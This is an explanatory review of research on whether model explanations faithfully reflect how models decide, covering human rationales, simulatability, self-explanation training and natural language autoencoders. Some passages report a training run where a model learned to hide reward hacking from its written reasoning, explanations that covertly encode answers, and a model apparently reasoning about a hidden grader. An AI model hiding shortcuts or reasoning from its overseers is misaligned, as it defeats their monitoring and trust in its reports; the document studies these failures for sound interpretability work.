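*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares highlights that language models produce on request with human ones. The study's current version covers four fairly small open models: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. Each model first answered a question about a text. If it was right, it was then asked to pick out the words that supported the answer.

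Agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on short English film reviews. On news articles that might contain signs of forced labour, it reached 0.48 for excessive overtime, which articles often signal with words like "hours", but no more than 0.17 for abuse of someone's vulnerability. On evidence about climate claims, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.24. The three annotators of that evidence had an average kappa of only 0.36 with each other, so a tool graded against their labels could not be expected to do much better.

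Brandl and Eberle then masked the chosen words a few at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer weakened. By this test, the models' rationales were at least as faithful as the human ones, especially for the first tenth of the text masked. Annotators tended to choose narrative words about the victims, such as "poverty" and "children", while the models' rationales contained more facts, places and figures.

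For both kinds of rationale, the researchers searched for the words whose removal had the largest effect and masked those first. When they masked the models' chosen words in random order, the effect was weaker. The models' rationales contained influential words, but the researchers had to test the effect of masking words to identify them. Two other methods, which score words by tracing the output back through the network, ranked the words without such a search and often gave high scores to formatting and to the marker that opens a text. These methods did worse at the start of the masking partly because only the rationales had the benefit of the search.

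On the long articles, the model's preference for the right answer sometimes fell and then recovered as more words were deleted. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing one phrase can change the meaning of the remaining evidence. The effect of deleting a word would then depend on which other words remain.

### Explanations that people prefer

Training on human rationales works if the aim is to please readers. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Both networks turn each sentence into a vector, weight the vectors and add them up. One learned its weights from the positive and negative labels alone. The other also learned from 1,800 reviews with human rationales, and its weight for a sentence is the estimated probability that a person would include it in a rationale. Each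 network explains its answer by highlighting the three sentences with the largest weights.

Crowdworkers compared the two networks' highlights for 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. They preferred the highlights from the network trained on rationales for 43 per cent of the reviews, preferred the other network's for 20 per cent, and found the two equally good for 36 per cent. The network trained without rationales often highlighted sentences about the plot, while the one trained with them highlighted verdicts such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

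The workers saw the network's answer and chose the highlights that best supported it. They could do this by reading the review, without knowing anything about the network. If a network had classified a review by its plot, the highlight about breathtaking performances would still have supported "positive" better, but it would have been a worse account of how the network reached that answer. The researchers also did not remove the highlighted sentences and run the networks again, which would have tested whether the answers depended on them.

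The supervised network was slightly more accurate, at 90 per cent compared with 88.5 per cent. That is a difference of three out of 200 test reviews. Strout and colleagues had also picked the best of several training runs for each network.

They also looked at a few reviews that both networks got wrong, though they consider the sample too small for a conclusion. The supervised network tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the other network more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. If the pattern holds, training on rationales would make explanations more persuasive when the answer is wrong, which is when readers most need a reason to doubt it.

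### What a reader assumes about a highlight

One response is to make the highlighted passage the model's only source of information. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) first train a model on whole texts and use it only to score the importance of each word. An extractor then uses these scores to select a short passage. The extractor can also be trained on human rationales. Finally, they train a separate classifier to answer from the selected passages alone. They call the passages faithful by construction because the classifier receives no other text.

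Jacovi and Goldberg accept that this guarantees which words the predictor received, but argue that it does not guarantee how readers will interpret the highlight. Suppose the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and the selector and predictor together have learned to produce the right label. The selector reads the whole review about Iran and, because of "Iran", in effect settles on "negative". Annotators would be unlikely to cite a country as a reason, so the selector passes on "disappointed" instead. The predictor then answers "negative" from that word alone.

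The predictor did use only "disappointed", but if the film had been about Hawaii, the selector would have passed different text to the predictor and the answer would have been "positive". A reader will wrongly conclude that the system just gave one word too much weight. Training on human rationales makes this worse because it rewards the selector for choosing a word that people would accept as a reason.

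The selector can also encode its decision in the pattern of the highlights. It might mark the beginning of a text for one answer and the end for another, and the predictor could then ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test for such signals, they trained a classifier to predict three systems' answers from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On news articles with four possible topics, it was right 35 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They note that the predictors could have used this signal, but that the result does not prove they did.

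Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to what social scientists call social attribution. When people hear how someone acted, they also assume an intention behind the action, and they do the same with machines. Readers may take a highlight as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything the decision needed, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. A system that selects text and then predicts from it does not guarantee that either reading is correct, because the selection step may already have determined the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require the explanation to describe the real chain of steps and the system to behave as readers will assume from seeing those steps.

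One proposed remedy is for the predictor to read the whole text and answer before a selector picks out some of the words. The system then checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The selection comes after the answer and so cannot have caused it, which means readers can safely treat the selected words as supporting evidence.

That guarantee is modest, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the highlight covers all the evidence. With the invented probabilities above, "disappointed" would pass verification because the model still favours "negative" at 0.60 when it reads only that word. The reader would learn that "disappointed" supports the answer but nothing about "Iran". An evaluator who wants to know what was left out also needs the highlight's comprehensiveness, which is only 0.04 here.

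### When supervision changes the model's strategy

The best argument for training a model on human rationales is that it can make them accurate descriptions of how the model decides. For example, a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow in the background might stop using the snow if it is trained with outlines around the wolf. Results with the neural harmonizer show that such training need not make a model less accurate. Whether it changes the model's strategy depends on what the training penalises and whether the model has an easier way to avoid the penalty.

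Supervising a separate explanation tool does not change the model's strategy. Strout and colleagues, however, supervised weights that are part of their network's computation, so training it to give verdicts more weight than plot sentences changes how much each contributes to the answer. This influences the strategy, but plot sentences still contribute, as does any plot detail inside a highlighted sentence.

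A stricter method is to remove everything except the rationale. Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on rationales alone, so the model couldn't use unmarked words. On three of the six datasets, it was more accurate than a model trained and tested on whole texts, which they take as a hopeful sign for learning from explanations.

But human highlights can reveal the answer. In WikiAttack, they cover about 35 per cent of a comment that contains an attack and less than 5 per cent of a harmless one. In E-SNLI, they cover close to 40 per cent of the words when one sentence implies the other, and 16 per cent when the sentences are unrelated in this sense. A model could learn to answer partly from the amount of highlighted text it receives. This would be a new strategy but not the human one, and it would fail on new texts unless they could be highlighted without using the answer.

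For image classifiers, builders often penalise sensitivity to tiny changes in the pixels outside the annotator's outline. A simple case shows how a model could satisfy this without giving up the snow. Let *z* be the share of the background covered in snow, and suppose

wolf score = 3z² − 2z³

The slope of this function is 6z(1 − z). If every training photograph has either no snow (z = 0) or nothing but snow (z = 1) behind the animal, the slope is 0 in all of them, so the penalty is also 0 and a saliency map based on slopes shows nothing in the background. Yet replacing the snow with grass lowers the score from 1 to 0. Training won't necessarily produce this function, but the penalty doesn't prevent it.

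The analyst can test for this by changing the whole background instead of a few pixels. In the fictional collection of 1,000 photographs, the snow model labelled the 25 wolves on grass "husky". If training with outlines has changed the model's strategy, it should label most of them "wolf". If it still labels them "husky" while its heat map covers the animal, the training has changed only the heat map. Correct labels would show that the model no longer depends on snow, but not that it uses the snout, because it could be using fur colour, which also lies inside the outline.

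As long as snow predicts the label for 95 per cent of the training photographs, rewarding right answers does little to stop the model relying on it. If the displayed explanation is easier to change than the strategy, training may well change the explanation instead.

A recent incident at Google shows this happening in a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, also called reward hacking, means earning a high grade without properly doing the task. The incident did not involve human rationales, so it is an analogy and not direct evidence about them.

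Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone who judged the model by its reasoning. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts it took that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

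In a comparable run where the written reasoning was hidden from the grading, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty on the text caused the drop in mentions. With the penalty, the model's reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

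Google could detect the change because it examined the solutions separately from the text that the penalty had shaped. A model trained to produce heat maps that resemble human outlines also needs a separate check, such as the test with replaced backgrounds.

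## Judging explanations by what a listener can infer from them

A builder can judge an explanation by what a listener could correctly infer from it about the model, rather than by how closely it matches the words people would have chosen. The explanation still uses human words, but the target model's own states or answers determine which words fit.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, worked out this idea for neural networks that send each other messages. They trained pairs of agents to play cooperative games. In one game, each agent drives a car to a destination and must avoid hitting the other agent's car, which it can't see. At each step, an agent receives an observation and its partner's latest message, chooses a move and sends a message back. Each message is a list of 64 numbers, and the agents are rewarded only for success in the game. The researchers call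 the resulting code "neuralese".

People played the same game by typing messages of one to three words. A simple way to translate neuralese would be to pair each agent message with what people tend to write in the same situation, much as Hendricks and colleagues trained their bird captions by pairing pictures with what people had written about them. This could produce wrong translations, because people and agents in the same state may send messages that serve different functions. An agent's car might transmit its exact coordinates where a human driver would only announce that she is entering the intersection. A talk by Andreas and colleagues gives the example of a difficult formula, to which one speaker responds "not sure" and another "yes". Pairing these responses because they occur together would translate "not sure" as "yes".

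### The belief that a message induces

Andreas and colleagues propose that two messages mean the same if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. Let *x_a* be what the speaker observes, *x_b* what the listener observes and *z* the message. The speaker sends *z* with probability p(z | x_a). A listener who applies Bayes' rule arrives at the belief

β(z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′, x_b)

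where the sum runs over every observation *x′* that the speaker might have made. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each of these possible observations. The formula works for a typed phrase and for a list of 64 numbers alike.

To compare two beliefs, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x) log( β(x) / β′(x) )

which is 0 if the beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. It is infinite if β′ rules out something that β allows. The score q(z, z′) for translating *z* as *z′* is the average divergence over situations in which speakers might use both messages, so a low score is good.

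The translation procedure has four steps:

1. Record games between agents and games between people. For each group, fit a model that estimates how likely each message is in each situation.
2. Draw a sample of situations. For each one, draw some alternatives that the speaker might have been in, given what the listener can see.
3. Take an agent's message and a candidate human phrase, and calculate the belief that each induces over the real situation and its alternatives. Average the divergences, with more weight on situations where both messages are likely.
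4. Repeat this for every candidate phrase and choose the one with the lowest score.

Human language enters only as evidence of what phrases mean to the people who use them. Nobody labels an agent's message.

### Semantic and pragmatic meaning

This view of meaning is semantic because it depends on what a message reveals about the world. On the rival, pragmatic view, the meaning of a message is the action it causes the listener to take. Andreas and colleagues use an example with three shapes to show that the two views can lead to different translations.

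Suppose the speaker receives a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon, each equally often, and the listener has to pull the lever that matches the shape's size, "large" or "small". The speaker's language has a word for each shape. The listener's language has only "few" for the triangle and "many" for the other two. A listener who can't tell which lever is right tosses a coin.

| Message | Belief: triangle | Belief: hexagon | Belief: octagon | Chance of pulling "large" |
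|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "many" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The divergence from "hexagon" to "many" is 1 × log(1 / 0.5), or about 0.69. The divergence from "hexagon" to "few" is infinite, because "few" rules out the hexagon. A semantic translator therefore chooses "many". A pragmatic translator chooses "few" because it makes the listener pull the correct lever, even though it does so by making the listener believe that the hexagon is a triangle. Over all three shapes, semantic translation leads to the correct lever two-thirds of the time, and pragmatic translation five-sixths of the time.

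Andreas and colleagues chose semantic translation because they wanted users to form true beliefs about the system as well as work with it.

### A bound on lost reward

Semantic translation has a cost in the shapes game, and the paper's first proposition limits how large such costs can be. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If the translation's score is at most *D*, then

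expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2D)

The proof uses the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any event. Replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any action by at most δ. The listener picks the best action under the translated belief. Expected rewards under that belief can be up to δ too low for the original best action and up to δ too high for the chosen one, so the listener loses at most 2δ. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most √(KL/2), so the loss is at most √(2 KL). Averaging over situations gives the bound.

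The bound is loose. For "hexagon" and "many", √(2 × 0.69) is about 1.18, which exceeds the whole reward. The bound guarantees a loss of no more than 0.1 only if the score is 0.005 or lower. The proposition also covers only an idealised game with one message and one action, so evidence about realistic games has to come from experiments.

### Recovering a rare human strategy

The other proposition deals with strategy divergence. Suppose that people use several strategies with no messages in common, and that only one strategy's messages match the agent's exactly, with a score of 0. Belief matching then translates every agent message into a message from that strategy, even if hardly anybody uses that strategy.

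The fictional snow model shows how this works. Treat its answer "wolf" as a message about the photograph. It gives this answer for 475 wolves and 25 huskies, all on snow. Suppose that 95 per cent of annotators describe the animal's snout and 5 per cent describe the background. About 90 per cent of the labels on these 500 photographs are then "long snout", so matching by co-occurrence would translate "wolf" as "long snout". The beliefs are as follows:

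| Message | Wolf on snow | Wolf on grass | Husky on snow | Husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's "wolf" | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "long snout" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| "snow" | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The label "snow" leads to the same belief as the model's answer, so its divergence is 0. "Long snout" rules out huskies on snow, so its divergence is infinite. Belief matching therefore chooses "snow", although only one annotator in twenty mentions the background. The label's rarity does not count against it, because Bayes' rule divides by how often people use the label.

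### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In two of them, the speaker tells the listener which of two images is the target; one game uses colours and the other uses bird photographs. In the driving game test, the listener reads a translated message and guesses which of two situations the speaker was in. Random guessing scores 0.50 in all three. The last column shows how well the listener did with messages in its own language.

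| Game | Speaker and listener | Co-occurrence matching | Belief matching | Shared language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Agent to person | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours | Person to agent | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds | Agent to person | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds | Person to agent | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving | Agent to person | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Driving | Person to agent | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

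On the colour task, a human listener did slightly better with the agent's translated messages than with messages from people. Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had found a better way to tell colours apart, and that the translation preserved it.

Driving is the hardest case, and people and agents have the most freedom to communicate differently in it. Co-occurrence matching scored 0.45 in both directions, which is below chance. Belief matching scored 0.57 from agent to person and 0.61 from person to agent, a clear improvement but still far from a shared language. A statistical model stood in for the human listeners, and it agreed with real people's judgements 83 per cent of the time on colours and 77 per cent on birds and driving.

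In another test, the researchers replayed recorded human games alongside an agent that received the person's translated messages. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with co-occurrence matching and 1.35 with random translations, compared with 1.93 when two agents played together. The pairs completed 67 per cent of the journeys with either matching method. Better translation of what a driver means therefore made only a small difference to the driving.

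*Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2017) also used a shared environment instead of paired texts. Two agents learned to describe and pick out images in different human languages, and could then translate between those languages. Since both agents learned from human captions, the experiment does not test what happens when one side uses a strategy that people lack.

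### When no human strategy resembles the agent's

The guarantee about rare strategies holds only if at least one person communicates as the agent does. Suppose no annotator of the wolf photographs mentions snow, and annotators misjudge 1 per cent of the snouts, which keeps the divergences finite. "Long snout" then scores about 0.24 and "short snout" about 4.4. The procedure returns the phrase with the lowest score, so it translates the snow model's "wolf" as "long snout", as a captioning model trained on human labels would. A user could notice the problem only by checking how far the lowest score is from 0.

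The candidate phrases are also limited. For birds, they were the 50 most common two-word phrases in human descriptions. For driving, they were the messages that people had sent more than three times. The method can't combine these phrases into a new description. It also needs to know how likely each situation is. The designers of a game can calculate this, but nobody can list all the situations in which someone might use a general language model.

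Andreas and colleagues suggest applying the method to any network in which one part encodes the input and another decodes it. Like a concept probe, a translation would describe what an activation reveals about the input, but not what the rest of the network does with it.

### Human observers who predict the model

In later methods, a listener predicts the model's answers instead of its situation. An explanation has high simulatability if it helps the listener predict what the model will do on other inputs. This test needs neither a list of phrases nor the probability of each situation, and it is grounded because predictions are checked against the model's actual answers.

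Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such a test with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. For each image they studied, some participants also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the classifier's answer. One control group saw no heat maps, and another saw maps of visually striking regions, made without using the classifier.

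The researchers withheld the heat maps while participants made their predictions. Otherwise, a map that merely encoded the answer, say by always highlighting the left side for "wolf", would have let participants predict perfectly without learning how the classifier worked. Withholding the maps also prevents the trick in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlighted words when the model was right and punctuation when it was wrong.

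One classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart, and the third confused two species of fox. The table shows participants' accuracy relative to the group without heat maps, combined over the three rounds. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Heat map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
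|---|---|---|---|
| Control, unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the wolves. After the second round, people who had learned with it predicted 85.7 per cent of the classifier's answers, compared with 66.2 per cent for those without heat maps. On foxes, no method helped. Colin and colleagues attribute this to heat maps showing only which parts of an image affect the classifier's answer. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which property of the ears matters. Across the three tasks, heat maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two categories.

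The researchers also evaluated the heat maps by deletion, a common measure of faithfulness that resembles comprehensiveness but removes pixels instead of words. Maps that scored higher were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. A faithful explanation may be too complicated to learn from, so an observer's failure does not prove that the explanation is unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

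In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) instead describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model acting as a judge.

### How much a language model's own explanation helps

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to explanations that language models give of their own answers. A model might judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will judge a similar patient. It guesses once from the original case and answer alone, and once with the explanation as well. Mayne and colleagues measure the difference by the normalised simulatability gain,

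NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers.

The accuracy of predictions made with an explanation must be compared with the accuracy of those made without one. A predictor that assumes the snow model classifies all 1,000 photographs correctly will be right about 950 of the model's answers. If it is then told that the model relies on long snouts, it will make the same 950 correct predictions, so this false explanation has an NSG of 0 even though the predictions are 95 per cent accurate. The explanation "It relies on snow" raises the accuracy to 100 per cent and has an NSG of 1.

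The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. Each pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Using real records avoids the odd inputs that inserting random words can produce. Explanations from every model helped the five predictors, with an NSG of between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

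Some of this benefit may come from seeing *any* sensible argument for the model's answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
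| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations produced a larger gain than the substitutes in every model family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged access to how they decide. But the substitutes, written without that access, produced 88 to 95 per cent of the same gain. An outsider's plausible account of the answer therefore provides most of the gain, and only the remaining 5 to 12 per cent is specific to the model explaining itself.

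The average also obscures serious failures. For 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Both choices fit a rule of sparing the women, which the explanation did not mention.

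NSG was lowest on moral dilemmas of this kind, at 6.0 per cent, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8 per cent. Some models answer inconsistently when asked again, which limits how well anyone could predict them. For Qwen3-32B, this capped NSG at 77.8 per cent, more than twice the measured 35.6 per cent.

### Training on measured behaviour

If researchers can measure what affects a model's answers, they can use those measurements as training labels in place of human explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with single words. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell, which is comprehensiveness applied to a single word. They then trained the model to name the word with the most influence. For "I hate waking up early",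 which the model classified as negative, that word might be "hate". To test an explanation, they blanked out the named word and checked whether the model's answer changed.

When the smaller of two Tulu-2 models classified short messages by sentiment, the word it named as influential changed its answer in 12.0 per cent of cases before training and 30.0 per cent afterwards. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead had almost no effect. Few answers depend on a single word, which limits how high this rate can go. Even the words chosen by measurement changed the answer in only 34.2 per cent of the examples that Doi and colleagues checked, so they call their training labels "pseudo-faithful". Models that had learned to name an influential word also became better at rewriting a sentence to reverse their own answer, a task they had not been trained on. But some results got worse, such as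 the smaller model's score for naming words on news topics, which fell from 24.8 to 19.9 per cent.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further and trained models to predict the results of interventions on activations. In one example, they replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether the next word from the target model, Qwen3-8B, would change, and to what. In another task, the target received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer if the hint were removed. The table shows how often each explainer's whole answer was correct.

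| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

These labels depend on what the target does, so an explainer can't get a high score by writing what a person would find convincing. The trained copy did better than the trained Llama, which supports the idea of privileged access. But the advantage may come from having similar activations. A third task was to describe what activates a direction inside Llama 3.1 8B. The closely related Llama 3 8B did about as well as a copy of the target, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse on ordinary activations.

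A model changes as it learns to explain itself, so its explanations might describe its old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training models on explanations of their original behaviour, with a penalty for departing from it. The models' behaviour still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time on questions with hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request. No training label had described this new behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

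Guo and colleagues then replaced activations at many points in the network and measured the effects on the model's answer and on its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. This is stronger evidence than accurate prediction alone, because it suggests that the explanation depends on the same activations as the answer.

Other researchers use measured behaviour as a reward. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the model earns a reward for mentioning a factor exactly when changing that factor changes its decision, so it earns nothing for citing a respectable factor that did not affect the decision.

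### Explanations of unplanned behaviour

Much of this training relies on planted hints, so researchers know in advance which part of the input might matter. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite work by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on more general questions. They therefore built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt.

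In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the inputs to *a* and *b*, the error occurred in 1 of 30. The model had apparently treated the inputs as the ends of a range because of their names, although the arithmetic did something else.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a verbalizer that learns by reconstructing activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated, with or without a tool, whether a given edit would change the target's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely how the concept affected the behaviour. When an edit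 did change the behaviour, the verbalizer explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

Training the target models themselves to predict the effects of edits worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and more mixed results. This difference matters because a yes-or-no prediction can only confirm a cause someone has already thought to ask about.

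### Why good prediction leaves the mechanism open

An explanation can let an observer predict a model's answers perfectly and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. For example, Claude says it carries the 1 when it adds, but it uses another method. An observer who believed Claude would still correctly predict its answer to any sum it gets right. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, rather than an account of the model's internal computation.

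Sometimes a user only needs a claim about behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes simulatability as a training objective, gives the example of a model whose explanation is "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". If this is accurate, a developer can tell, without knowing which layers detect "bomb", that the model will refuse harmless questions about bath bombs and answer dangerous ones that avoid the word.

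The choice of test inputs also limits what a successful prediction can show. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier responded to snow or to a light background at the bottom of the picture. If snow is the only pale ground in the test photographs, a listener told "it relies on snow" will predict the same answers as one told "it relies on pale pixels at the bottom". Their predictions would differ for a husky on a white carpet. But even if the classifier labels that husky a wolf, the result does not show how the network detects pale pixels or whether it has another way of reaching the same answer.

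To find that out, an analyst has to intervene on the activations. Explainers trained on the results of such interventions can speed this up by predicting what an experiment would show. Li and colleagues still recommend that researchers always check a model's descriptions of itself against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

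## Training explanations to reconstruct the model's activations

A natural language autoencoder pairs a verbalizer, which describes an activation in words, with a second network trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions, so in principle it needs no answers from people or from a language model imitating them.

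Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one. Bazzani and Mossing write in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that auditors now commonly use natural language autoencoders to examine models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, they helped researchers find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

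### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model:

1. The target model stays as it is. It reads a text, and the researchers record its activation *h* for one token at one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with *h* inserted in place of one token. It writes an explanation *z* of a few short passages.
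3. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that *h* came from. It reads the explanation but not the original text, and a learned transformation turns its own last activation into an estimate R(z) of *h*.

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the estimate,

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

with all activations scaled to length 1. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

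FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives a squared distance of 0.50 and the explanations bring it down to 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each step adjusts its weights to bring R(z) closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because gradients can't pass through its choice of words. In the version for open models, it writes several explanations of each activation, the reconstructor's error determines the reward for each, and training makes the explanations with higher rewards more likely. Both networks learn at the same time. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

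### Claude's guesses as starting labels

In practice, training still starts with labels. When the researchers began with plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

The researchers therefore added a starting phase. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation of the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This phase alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

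The instructions asked Claude for the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting the next words, and told it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its summaries are an informed reader's guesses, much like the labels used to train a verbalizer to answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these leading instructions introduce unknown biases. They tried to limit the biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of chats, where Claude would have to guess the thoughts of an assistant like itself, but they did not study the effect carefully.

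Claude's guesses also influence the later training, through a penalty on the verbalizer for drifting away from the style it learned first. In simplified form,

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β × KL( current verbalizer ‖ starting verbalizer )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two verbalizers' probabilities for the next word. Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.01. The penalty helps to keep the explanations readable, and Claude's characteristic short paragraphs survive to the end of training. But it also holds the verbalizer close to text that Claude wrote without looking inside the target model. Suppose the target model relies on a feature that Claude would never mention. A description of that feature might improve the reconstruction, but the verbalizer would have to find it by trial and error while the penalty pulled it back towards Claude's way of describing texts.

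### Rabbits, Russian replies and a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations of Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, with other evidence about the model. In one case, Claude had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude had written the next one, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

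Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

Then they pushed Claude's activation in the direction Δ. With a strong enough push, the rabbit no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

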